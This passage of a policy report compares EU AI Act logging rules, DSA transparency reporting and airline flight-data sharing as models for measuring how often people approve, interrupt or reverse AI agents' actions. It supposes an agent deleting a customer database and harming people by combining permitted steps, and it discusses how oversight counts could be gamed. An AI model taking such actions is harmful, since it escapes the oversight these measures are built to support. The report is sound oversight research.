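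Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, or that help the provider and deployer monitor it. For most systems, the Act doesn't list which events to record, so the recruitment agent's log could include every tool call, or little more than the final rankings.

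The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in security footage against a police database. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs for these systems to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. An authority could use these fields to calculate how long each use lasted and how many people checked each match. Legislators were evidently able to specify the data needed for such statistics, but did so only for this technology.

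Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. The company whose servers run the recruitment agent, either the software firm or the supermarket, will probably hold the log. Neither article covers Anthropic's records of the agent's API requests, but the software firm and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

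If companies keep logs for only six months, a regulator who asks in January for figures on the previous year could find that they have already deleted the logs from its first half. Some harms, including the hiring bias that Chan and colleagues worry about, also take longer than six months to appear. Companies could keep monthly totals after deleting job applicants' personal details, but the Act doesn't require them to calculate any.

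National authorities can demand a provider's logs but must keep them confidential, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems on sale. The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses the agent, but need not say how often its recruiters overrule it.

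Biometrics are again the main exception to this reliance on requests. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use biometric identification after the event, for example on recorded footage, must report their use every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The reports may combine several deployments and must leave out sensitive police data. These articles come closest here to requiring usage statistics, but they don't specify any figures or require anyone to publish the reports.

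### Monitoring after sale and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review data on how their systems perform in use. Where relevant, this includes how a system interacts with other AI systems. For example, the recruitment agent's provider might need to check how the agent treats applications that other agents wrote.

Each provider must have a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt detailed rules by February 2026, including a template and a list of what a plan must contain (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter IX*). That list could have required every provider to count runs and human corrections in the same way. The EU's amendments replaced these rules with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, to give providers more flexibility. The Commission could still include common counts in the template, but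 providers could ignore them.

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The threshold is far lower than in California's SB 53, because one death is enough, as is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the recruitment agent systematically rejected women, for example, its provider might have to report that.

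The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. But Article 73 doesn't require a provider to state how many applications its agent handled, so these reports lack a denominator too. The provider's logs might contain the number, but an authority would have to ask each company for them separately.

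### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

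The postponement doesn't mention the duty to report incidents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists as in force since August 2026. The duty probably has little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

Systems on the market before the new dates will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear how long an agent would stay exempt, because the amendments don't specify whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change. Providers often replace the model, and doing so can change an agent's behaviour more than redesigning its software would.

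### A recruitment agent and a coding assistant

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Running for 20 hours without supervision doesn't make an agent high-risk.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), some agents in health care, employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement may qualify as high-risk, but working in one of these fields isn't enough by itself. A provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk can treat it as exempt, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. An agent that ranks job applicants is unlikely to qualify for this exemption, though one that only converts CVs to a standard format might. The Commission published draft guidelines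 on classification in 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

A coding assistant normally falls outside the high-risk rules, because writing software is not one of the listed uses. Even if it deleted a company's customer database, Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not require anyone to have a log of what it did. Most of the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI use to write their own code also fall outside these rules.

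A general-purpose agent can move from one group to the other. Suppose the supermarket gives Claude Code a folder of applications and asks for a shortlist. Anthropic did not sell Claude Code as a recruitment tool, but the supermarket may become the provider of a high-risk system by using it as one. Anthropic would then normally have to help the supermarket comply, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might therefore leave the supermarket to arrange its own logging. Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default, while the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The manager screening the applications may not know about these rules, so statistics drawn from the Act's logs would probably miss a good deal of AI screening.

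The July amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. That would include Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The office can order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and retain data, and it can appoint outside auditors. These strong powers exist to check compliance with the Act, which imposes few requirements on ordinary coding assistants.

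### General-purpose models and numbers of users

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models individually.

Under the second route, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it (Annex XIII). It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which there is no threshold. The criteria also include the model's access to tools. The leading models already exceed the computing threshold, so user numbers mostly matter for smaller models that become popular.

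Even an accurate count of business users would show little about autonomy, because a firm that asks a model one question a month counts the same as a firm that runs 5,000 agents around the clock.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose that companies with many users report each month how many people sent each model more than a set number of requests. They expect this to be cheap because most companies probably track these numbers already, but they don't address whether the Act allows authorities to require the reports. They reject surveys, partly because people often don't know which model they are using.

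They also decided against counting API requests, because one user can make many. That is sensible for finding models whose biases could influence millions of people, but for agents, a sharp rise in requests per user would be one of the more useful warning signs. Their count also leaves out people who only receive an automated decision. If the supermarket's agent ranked 100,000 applicants, none of them would count as users of the model.

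Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk agree to keep monitoring those risks after release, to give the AI Office a report on each model and update it, and to report serious incidents. Article 55 of the Act also requires incident reporting, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The Code's third draft listed numbers of business and end users among the possible sources of systemic risk, but Röttger and colleagues found that it gave them little prominence and that its four main risks all came from advanced capabilities. The Code sets no common measures of how long agents run or how often people intervene, so a company could look for signs that people are using its model to plan cyberattacks without calculating how often they interrupt its agents.

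### From a stored log to a public statistic

Suppose the EU wanted to publish how often recruiters overrule AI agents. Companies would need a shared definition of "overrule", someone would have to add up the cases, and the total would have to reach an authority that published it. The Act provides little of this for recruitment and somewhat more for biometric identification:

| Step | Recruitment agent | Biometric identification after the event |
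|---|---|---|
| Record events | Required | Required |
| Define events in common | No | Minimum contents for each log |
| Add them up | No | Annual report, with no set figures |
| Send the result to an authority | Logs on request | Every year |
| Publish it | No | No |

The gaps make sense given the logs' purpose. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, describes records as a way to trace how a system performs, check compliance and support monitoring. An authority can do all of that one system at a time, without figures comparable across companies.

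Technical standards could supply some of the definitions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as a reference for operational logs. A security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, is more relevant to autonomy statistics. It calls for logs of security-critical actions to show who approved each action, when, and what was decided, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). A company that followed it could calculate approval rates for those actions.

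However, the log may miss much human intervention. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate and supervise. If a recruiter reads the agent's ranking and phones a colleague to say it should be ignored, the log will show a normal run with no intervention. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the legal recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible.

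Work split among several agents is even harder to count. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that there may then be no single log of the whole decision. If one agent reads the applications, another checks references and a third ranks the candidates, each may keep its own log. Adding up the logs could count every applicant three times, while a recruiter's correction might appear in only one of them.

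None of this work has yet led to rules on counting what agents do. The July amendments list "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. A duty to publish would have a precedent in EU law, since the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish regular figures on how they moderate content.

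## Transparency reports under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, comes closer than any other existing law to requiring published statistics on AI agents. Under it, online platforms must publish how many posts they remove, how many accounts they suspend and how often software makes these decisions alone. Although platforms have challenged some state disclosure laws in US courts, the largest ones have published these figures in the EU since 2023.

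Anyone writing rules for agents would have to decide what counts as one action, when a decision is automated and how companies should report errors. The EU has already had to decide these things for content moderation, though moderation systems make a narrower range of decisions than agents, which may do almost anything their tools allow.

### What platforms must publish

Article 15 of the Act requires companies that carry or host other people's content, except small ones, to publish a report every year. Article 24 requires online platforms to add figures on disputes and suspensions. Article 42 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months.

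| Subject | Main figures | Who must report them |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Removals, suspensions and other restrictions, by type of violation | All covered companies |
| Automation | Decisions made solely by software, with its accuracy, precision and recall | All, with a breakdown by language for the largest platforms |
| Complaints | Number received | All |
| Outcomes of complaints | Decisions upheld or reversed, median time | Online platforms |
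| Staff | Moderators, and how many know each EU language | The largest platforms |
| Users | Monthly average in each EU country | The largest platforms and search engines |

The Act also requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must send a copy, with personal data removed, to a public database "without undue delay". Each entry gives the type of violation, the restriction and the relevant dates. It also records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

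The European Commission opened this database in September 2023. In its first 100 days it received about 1.49 billion entries, over two-thirds of them from Google Shopping. Because the database and the reports describe the same decisions, anyone can add up a platform's entries and compare the total with its report.

### Checking the database against the reports

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compares the transparency reports of the eight largest social media platforms with all 353 million entries they submitted to the database over 100 days. TikTok's report put the automated share of its content removals at 45%, but its database entries put it at 95%. X reported that software took 74% of its actions on accounts and 37% of its actions on content, yet it marked all its database entries as manual. X also recorded every decision as taken on the day the content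 appeared, which is hard to believe if human moderators made them all.

Facebook's mismatch is the most relevant to agents. In its report, Facebook attributed about 94% of removals to automation, but it marked none of its entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Facebook's owner, Meta, may have called these decisions partially automated because its staff check the software's accuracy. By the same reasoning, a company that reviewed one in every 10,000 of its agents' actions could report that people were involved in all of them.

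*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion entries from March to October 2024 and found little improvement. X still marked 99% of its decisions as manual, and in one day TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries that listed content as moderated before it was posted. Platforms put about 41% of decisions in the vague category "scope of platform service", compared with 43% at the start.

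The period included the 2024 European Parliament elections, for which the platforms said they had taken special measures. Tessa and colleagues found almost no trace of these in the data. One exception was a surge in LinkedIn's removals of comments containing election misinformation, which they could identify only because LinkedIn had used a specific label. They caution that the other platforms may have acted in ways that the database doesn't record.

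*Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study of 131 million entries, concludes that the database's design contributes to the problem by leaving platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose.

### A common template

The early reports were also hard to compare. In the first round under the DSA, TikTok's figures covered one month, X's 54 days and Meta's 159 days. Many platforms did not clearly explain how they calculated their statistics, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

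*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore set a common template. Since July 2025, the largest services have had to collect data for the same six-month periods and publish it in a machine-readable format within two months of the end of each period. The template lists the categories of violation and requires the subcategories to add up to the total. Companies can correct an old report, but they must explain the change and keep every version public for five years.

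In these reports, a company enters zero if something could have happened but didn't, and leaves the field blank if it could not have happened. This rule would be especially useful for agents. If an agent had no stop button, its maker would have to leave the number of interruptions blank instead of reporting a zero that looks impressive.

The first reports under the template came out in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them with 630 million database entries from the same eight platforms. The table gives the number of times each platform enforced its own terms and conditions without an outside complaint or order:

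| Platform | Database entries, July–December 2025 | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

The two columns should be about the same, and for Facebook and Pinterest they nearly are. YouTube, however, reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Some of Snapchat's gap could come from how it classified actions, since it attributed 1.76 million database entries to outside notices but only about 3,000 actions in its report. Even counting those entries, Snapchat reported eight times as many actions as it entered in the database.

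The accuracy figures were also hard to interpret. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and a recall of 52% (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught). All three figures can be correct when few posts break the rules. If 1,000 posts in a million do, and the software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless ones, it misses nearly half of the violations but still classifies about 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from the accuracy figure alone.

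YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. It probably calculated the two figures differently; otherwise, its software misses nearly every violation in users' content. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat also broke their figures down by country, although the template specified language. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

Even counting users proved difficult. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Its owner, Google, complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users, and said it could count people more than once because privacy protections limit tracking across devices.

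### What auditors found

The largest services must also undergo an outside audit every year. KPMG, which sells auditing services, compares the results for 23 of these services in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The share of negative opinions fell in a year from about 31% to 22% on the main reporting duty in Article 15, and from 26% to 14% on the duty to send entries to the database.

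Auditors found published reports that did not match the company's internal data, and calculations that nobody had documented or verified. Some reports lacked accuracy figures for automated tools. Some companies had sent duplicate entries to the database or failed to send entries at all. Outside researchers can spot a mismatch between two public figures, but an auditor with access to the internal data is more likely to find out which one is wrong.

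A favourable audit doesn't guarantee good data. X's auditors gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but researchers found the same implausible "manual" entries in X's data from 2024 and from late 2025. The audits KPMG compared predate the first reports under the common template, so they don't show whether the template has helped.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

In 2026 an AI product came under the Act's strictest tier for the first time. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, more than three times the threshold for that tier. On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, and its first report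 under them is due about a month later.

The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine covers the part that retrieves information but not the conversational part (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability for content.

The choice of label also affects which statistics a service must report. Under the template, only platforms have to report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, and only the largest platforms have to count their moderators or break down accuracy by language. As a search engine, ChatGPT will have to report how many users it has in each country, its moderation decisions and the overall accuracy of its automated moderation.

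None of this would show how autonomously ChatGPT acts. If someone asks it to find a hotel and it then books one, the booking is neither a search nor a moderation decision. The Act's user counts are also supposed to leave out bots. That makes sense for estimating how many people a platform reaches, but it means a rise in visits by agents should not appear in the figures.

Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about ChatGPT's designation to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise it (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). Still, the designation shows that a published user count can bring an AI product under stricter rules within months. A count of agent runs could serve as a similar trigger.

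### An equivalent row for an AI agent

A template for agents could borrow much of this structure. Each row would cover one product, one half-year and one field of use, such as software or health care. The table below shows such a row for the coding run described at the start, in which a programmer asked Claude Code, running in manual mode, to fix failing tests.

| DSA figure | Equivalent for an agent | Value in the coding run | Agreed definition? |
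|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation measures taken | Actions | 9 tool calls, 8 of which ran to the end | Mostly |
| Measures taken solely by software | Share of actions that a person approved | 6 of 9 | No |
| None | Interruptions | 1 in 3 turns | No |
| Decisions reversed after complaints | Actions reversed | 0 or 1 | No |
| Accuracy, precision and recall | Error rate | Unknown | No |

Actions are the easiest field to report because companies already count tool calls, but one call can run a script that deletes 1,000 customer records. The DSA template deals with a similar problem by counting both the notices a platform receives and the items they concern. If one notice covers ten posts and another covers a single post, the platform reports two notices and 11 items. An agent's row could likewise give the number of tool calls and the number of records, files or payments they changed, at least for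 the actions that matter most.

Reports on how agents' actions are approved could repeat the DSA's problem with "automated". Under the DSA template, companies report how many decisions software made alone and how many it played no part in, which leaves no obvious place for the cases in between. An agent's action might be approved individually by a person, covered by a standing permission the user set earlier, approved by another model, or not approved at all. Separate counts for these four cases would be more useful than one percentage, and would prevent a company from doing what Meta seems to have done with "partially automated".

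DSA transparency reports cover completed decisions, not work in progress, so they have no equivalent of interruptions. Whoever writes a reporting template for agents would have to settle the open questions about intervention rates without a precedent.

Reversals look simple in content moderation because a platform can restore a post. In the coding run, the agent edited a file, ran the tests and edited the file again. If the second edit undid part of the first, someone would have to decide whether that was a reversal or normal work. A low reversal rate could also be a bad sign, because an agent that took more irreversible actions, such as sending emails or deleting files that have no backup, might have fewer reversals.

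An error rate is the hardest to define for agents. A moderator can compare a removed post with a written rule, but there may be many acceptable ways to fix a program, and a fix that passes its tests may still be wrong. Precision and recall would work better for the systems that monitor agents. For the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, precision would be the share of blocked actions that should have been blocked, and recall would be the share of dangerous actions it blocked. To estimate recall, Anthropic would have to check a sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

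The template's categories would also need to be chosen carefully. If "general office work" were one of the fields of use, companies might report as much under it as platforms report under "scope of platform service", and a regulator could not tell which agents handle payroll or medical records.

It is also less clear who should fill in the row for an agent. A platform makes its own moderation decisions and holds the full record of them, but the records of an agent's work are often split among several companies.

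### Volume without accountability

HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, examined seven large platforms' 2024 DSA transparency reports and argued that they fall short of true accountability for how platforms handle illegal content. It expects the common template to fix only some of the reports' faults and perhaps create new ones. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site about constitutional law, argues more broadly that publishing reports has become the goal, at the expense of what the transparency duties were meant to achieve.

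The studies of the database give this charge considerable support. Tessa and colleagues had 1.58 billion entries and still could not tell whether most platforms had done anything different for an election. Similarly, a company could publish billions of agent tool calls, sorted by country and month, without anyone learning whether people catch the dangerous ones.

The European Commission argues in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the figures in the first reports under the Digital Services Act's harmonised template help regulators and civil society hold platforms to account. Some evidence supports this. Negative audit opinions have become less common, and a common format let researchers check eight platforms' reports by computer. By January 2026 the Commission had also sent 58 formal requests for information under the Act, which led to 15 investigations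 and one fine.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 partly because of X's poor transparency, so the data did have consequences. Two years later, X was still marking nearly all of its decisions as manual. But without the database, researchers would have had only X's own report, which was among the most detailed of the eight, and much less reason to doubt it.

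## Airline flight data sharing

Airlines in the United States voluntarily send data on ordinary flights to a non-profit organisation. They remove names from the data, and the public sees very little of it. These terms are almost the opposite of those for platforms under the Digital Services Act. In exchange for them, airlines share far more detail than any platform publishes, including measurements of speed and descent from individual flights.

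Airline flight data sharing is the best-developed precedent for confidential reporting by AI companies. It has helped airlines find hazards before anyone was hurt. But it did not prevent a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people, although several databases already held evidence of the danger.

### From one landing to a national trend

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has a program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes it as a way for airlines and pilots to share combined, anonymous data so that the FAA can monitor national trends and direct its resources to the main risks.

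A typical target is the unstable approach, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too steeply. For example, an airline might set a limit of 1,000 feet per minute on descent once an aircraft is below 1,000 feet.

1. Recorders on board store the altitude, airspeed, descent rate and other measurements throughout the flight.
2. Staff download the data, and software compares it with the airline's limits. One aircraft was descending at 1,400 feet per minute when it passed 800 feet, so the software flags the flight.
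3. An analyst checks whether the reading is real or came from a faulty sensor, and looks for an explanation such as a strong tailwind.
4. The airline counts the confirmed cases at each runway. If 60 in 1,000 approaches to one runway are too steep, compared with 15 in 1,000 elsewhere, the design of the approach may be at fault.
5. The airline sends its data to a national pool, where analysts can see whether other airlines have the same trouble at that runway.

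AVweb's *FOQA* gives a similar hypothetical case, in which one flight in five descends too steeply on a particular approach and the approach is redesigned as a result. Disciplining individual pilots would not have changed the approach.

The FAA and the industry launched the national pool, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), in 2007 (FAA, 2021). Twenty US airlines were analysing their flight data by then or soon after, but Rosenkrans (2008) reported that until 2008 none had a robust way to compare itself with the rest of the industry. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

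Recorders show what an aircraft did but not why, so ASIAS also collects written reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. A separate program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has collected such reports since 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots can admit mistakes without sending the admission to the regulator. Experts screen each report for urgent hazards, remove identifying details and add it to a database that anyone can search. The reports explain problems such as misheard instructions and confusing charts well, but they are a poor guide to how often these problems occur, because filing is voluntary.

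### Why airlines agree to share

Airlines and pilots had obvious reasons to worry about who would see this data. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) recalls that the foundation's own 1993 study called such programs one of the most powerful safety tools available, but also treated data protection as critical. The American scheme answers those worries with four protections:

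- **Identities:** airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before they submit data.
- **Enforcement:** under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved program against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.
- **Publication:** federal rules protect pilots' accepted reports from public release, and ASIAS restricts its confidential data to participants.
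- **Custody:** the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the pooled data. NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), from a business aviation association, calls it a "trusted third party".

A board of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions controls how anyone uses the data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The ASIAS board must approve each request and the publication of any information the NTSB receives, so airlines have a say in what the public learns from an investigation into an airline's crash.

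Most of the world requires airlines to analyse their flight data. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, requires a flight data analysis program for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass of more than 27 tonnes. Countries put the rule into their own law, and some regulators publish guidance on it, such as Australia's CASA in *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for Air Transport Operations* (2025). In the United States, the FAA still described the equivalent program, FOQA, as voluntary in 2026.

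The international rule also requires these programs to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. It requires each airline to analyse its own flights, but not to publish the results. A law on AI agents could similarly require every large deployer to measure how often people stop its agents, while keeping the figures confidential.

### Hazards found and accidents avoided

The clearest evidence that data sharing helps comes from the hazards analysts found in the pooled data. In one early study, they examined false or excessive warnings in Northern California from the system that alerts pilots when they are too close to the ground. They used the findings to identify other places with many such warnings. According to ASIAS, the first industry safety measures based entirely on its data, without a prior accident or incident, came in 2014. That same year, the FAA used ASIAS data to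 warn airlines about attempts to take off with the wing flaps retracted, which can leave an aircraft unable to climb.

Nobody knows how many crashes these actions prevented. US passenger airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, which fits the view that data sharing works. But during those years Congress also required new airline pilots to have more experience, and airlines replaced older aircraft. Luck may also have contributed. Even if major crashes happened once every eight years on average, there would be about a 14% chance of going 16 years without one.

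Frequent events give better evidence of whether a change worked. If steep approaches at a runway fell from 60 to 20 per 1,000 after a redesign, and stayed the same at similar runways nearby, the redesign would be the likely cause. AI companies could test changes to agents in the same way, because interruptions and reversed actions are common enough to compare before and after.

### What official auditors found

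Government auditors have examined ASIAS twice, and both times found growing membership but weak use of the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reports that participation had grown from 11 airlines to 44. These airlines' confidential safety data covered 95% of US airline operations, but recorder data covered about 41%. One airline captured 60 to 75% of its monthly data because it lacked staff to download the rest.

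ASIAS had no recorder data for some types of aircraft, including types that made 100,000 to 360,000 flights a year. The auditors' examples, such as the Saab 340 and the Beech 1900, are small propeller aircraft well below 27 tonnes, so the international rule would not have covered them either.

The FAA also barred its own airline inspectors from the confidential data. In a survey, 216 of the 292 inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. Another 183 respondents did not report knowing of ASIAS. In 2009, the FAA said it would share trends with its flight standards staff in 2010, but it then postponed this until December 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to national trends.

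The FAA argued in its defence that the airlines' voluntary programs were never meant for monitoring them. That is a good reason to keep one airline's records from the inspector who oversees it, but a much weaker reason to withhold national trends, which identify no one and could help inspectors decide what to look for.

By September 2020, ASIAS included airlines responsible for 99% of operations, but the FAA did not expect it to be fully able to predict risks until 2025. The agency also had weaknesses in how it used data outside ASIAS. In March 2025, AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* listed a combined safety dashboard and procedures for analysing safety data among the work that auditors had reviewed.

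### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided while the jet was approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. NTSB investigators then searched existing data for earlier close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | Close encounters | Who had access |
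|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports by airline pilots | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Cockpit alarms ordering an evasive manoeuvre | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
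| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been within the rules, because pilots can agree to keep clear of another aircraft by sight and the radar data does not show when they did.

The NTSB calculates that 85 radar encounters within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically (a different 85 from those in the pilots' reports) make up 0.004% of 944,179 flight operations, but the correct share is 0.009%. It also gives the 348 encounters within 500 feet as 5.6 a month, but the average over the full 86 months would be 4.0. The published average implies 62 months of data, which would fit if the analysis left out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic reduced traffic.

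Near the airport, cockpit alarms ordered pilots to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. This rate would have been one of the most natural statistics to publish, and a reassuring one, but it left out the part of the approach where the aircraft collided. The system suppresses these alarms when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, to avoid false warnings, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. An agent's intervention rate could mislead in the same way if the agent did its riskiest work overnight, when nobody was there to interrupt it.

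Human review did not help much either. An automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, including four months after the collision, and reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that these reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. AI companies that review flagged transcripts could make the same mistake by checking only whether an agent had permission for each step. An agent with permission to read a customer list and send email might still do serious harm by combining the two.

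The data was also split among organisations. PSA could not see the FAA's radar measurements and waited three to six months for the data it submitted to appear in ASIAS. The Army did not participate in ASIAS and had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

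However, more sharing might not have prevented the crash. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this data and missed the risk. After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB lists the route's placement and the failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and the lack of effective data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor.

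Publication might have made the controllers harder to ignore. With a public map of close encounters, an airline, a pilots' union or a member of Congress could have asked why so many occurred in the same places. The NTSB has now recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. Such a database can fall out of date. The FAA stopped updating an earlier public database of near midair collisions in 2021 because of a software change.

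### How far the model suits AI agents

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* already proposes something close to this model for AI companies, with confidential reports to governments and combined industry totals.

Pooling could be especially useful for agents because many of them run on the same few models. Suppose ten banks use the same model to pay invoices, and in one month it makes two duplicate payments at each bank. Each bank might dismiss its two cases as bad luck. Pooled data would show 20 cases with a common cause, much as ASIAS can show that several airlines have trouble at the same runway.

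Airliners measure altitude and airspeed in standard units, but AI companies have no standard way to count an agent's turns, so two companies can report counts that differ sixfold for the same work. Even in aviation, the number of close encounters near Washington could be 15,214 or 85, depending on what distance counts as close. Investigators could calculate both numbers because they had the aircraft's positions. A shared pool of data on AI agents should therefore include the times of actions, approvals and interruptions as well as finished rates, so that analysts can calculate rates under any definition.

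Reporting delays would also matter more for AI agents than for aircraft. A lag of three to six months is tolerable for an aircraft that will fly for 20 years, but an agent's maker might replace the model and change the default approval setting before the figures appeared.

Anonymity is easier to protect among 45 airlines than among a handful of leading AI developers. Banks and hospitals that deploy agents are far more numerous, so the aviation model may suit them better.

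Airlines and AI companies may differ most in what they compete over. Airlines do not sell tickets by advertising how rarely their approaches are unstable, and a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them. AI companies share a similar interest in avoiding a disaster, but they also sell autonomy. Anthropic's February study led with longer unattended runs. Unless a confidential pool's rules prevented it, a company could keep publishing its most flattering figures while sharing its reversal rates only within the pool.

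Secrecy would also prevent the kind of checking that exposed X and TikTok, whose public figures contradicted each other. In return, companies might disclose failures they would never publish under their own names, and many of their legal objections to publication would no longer apply.

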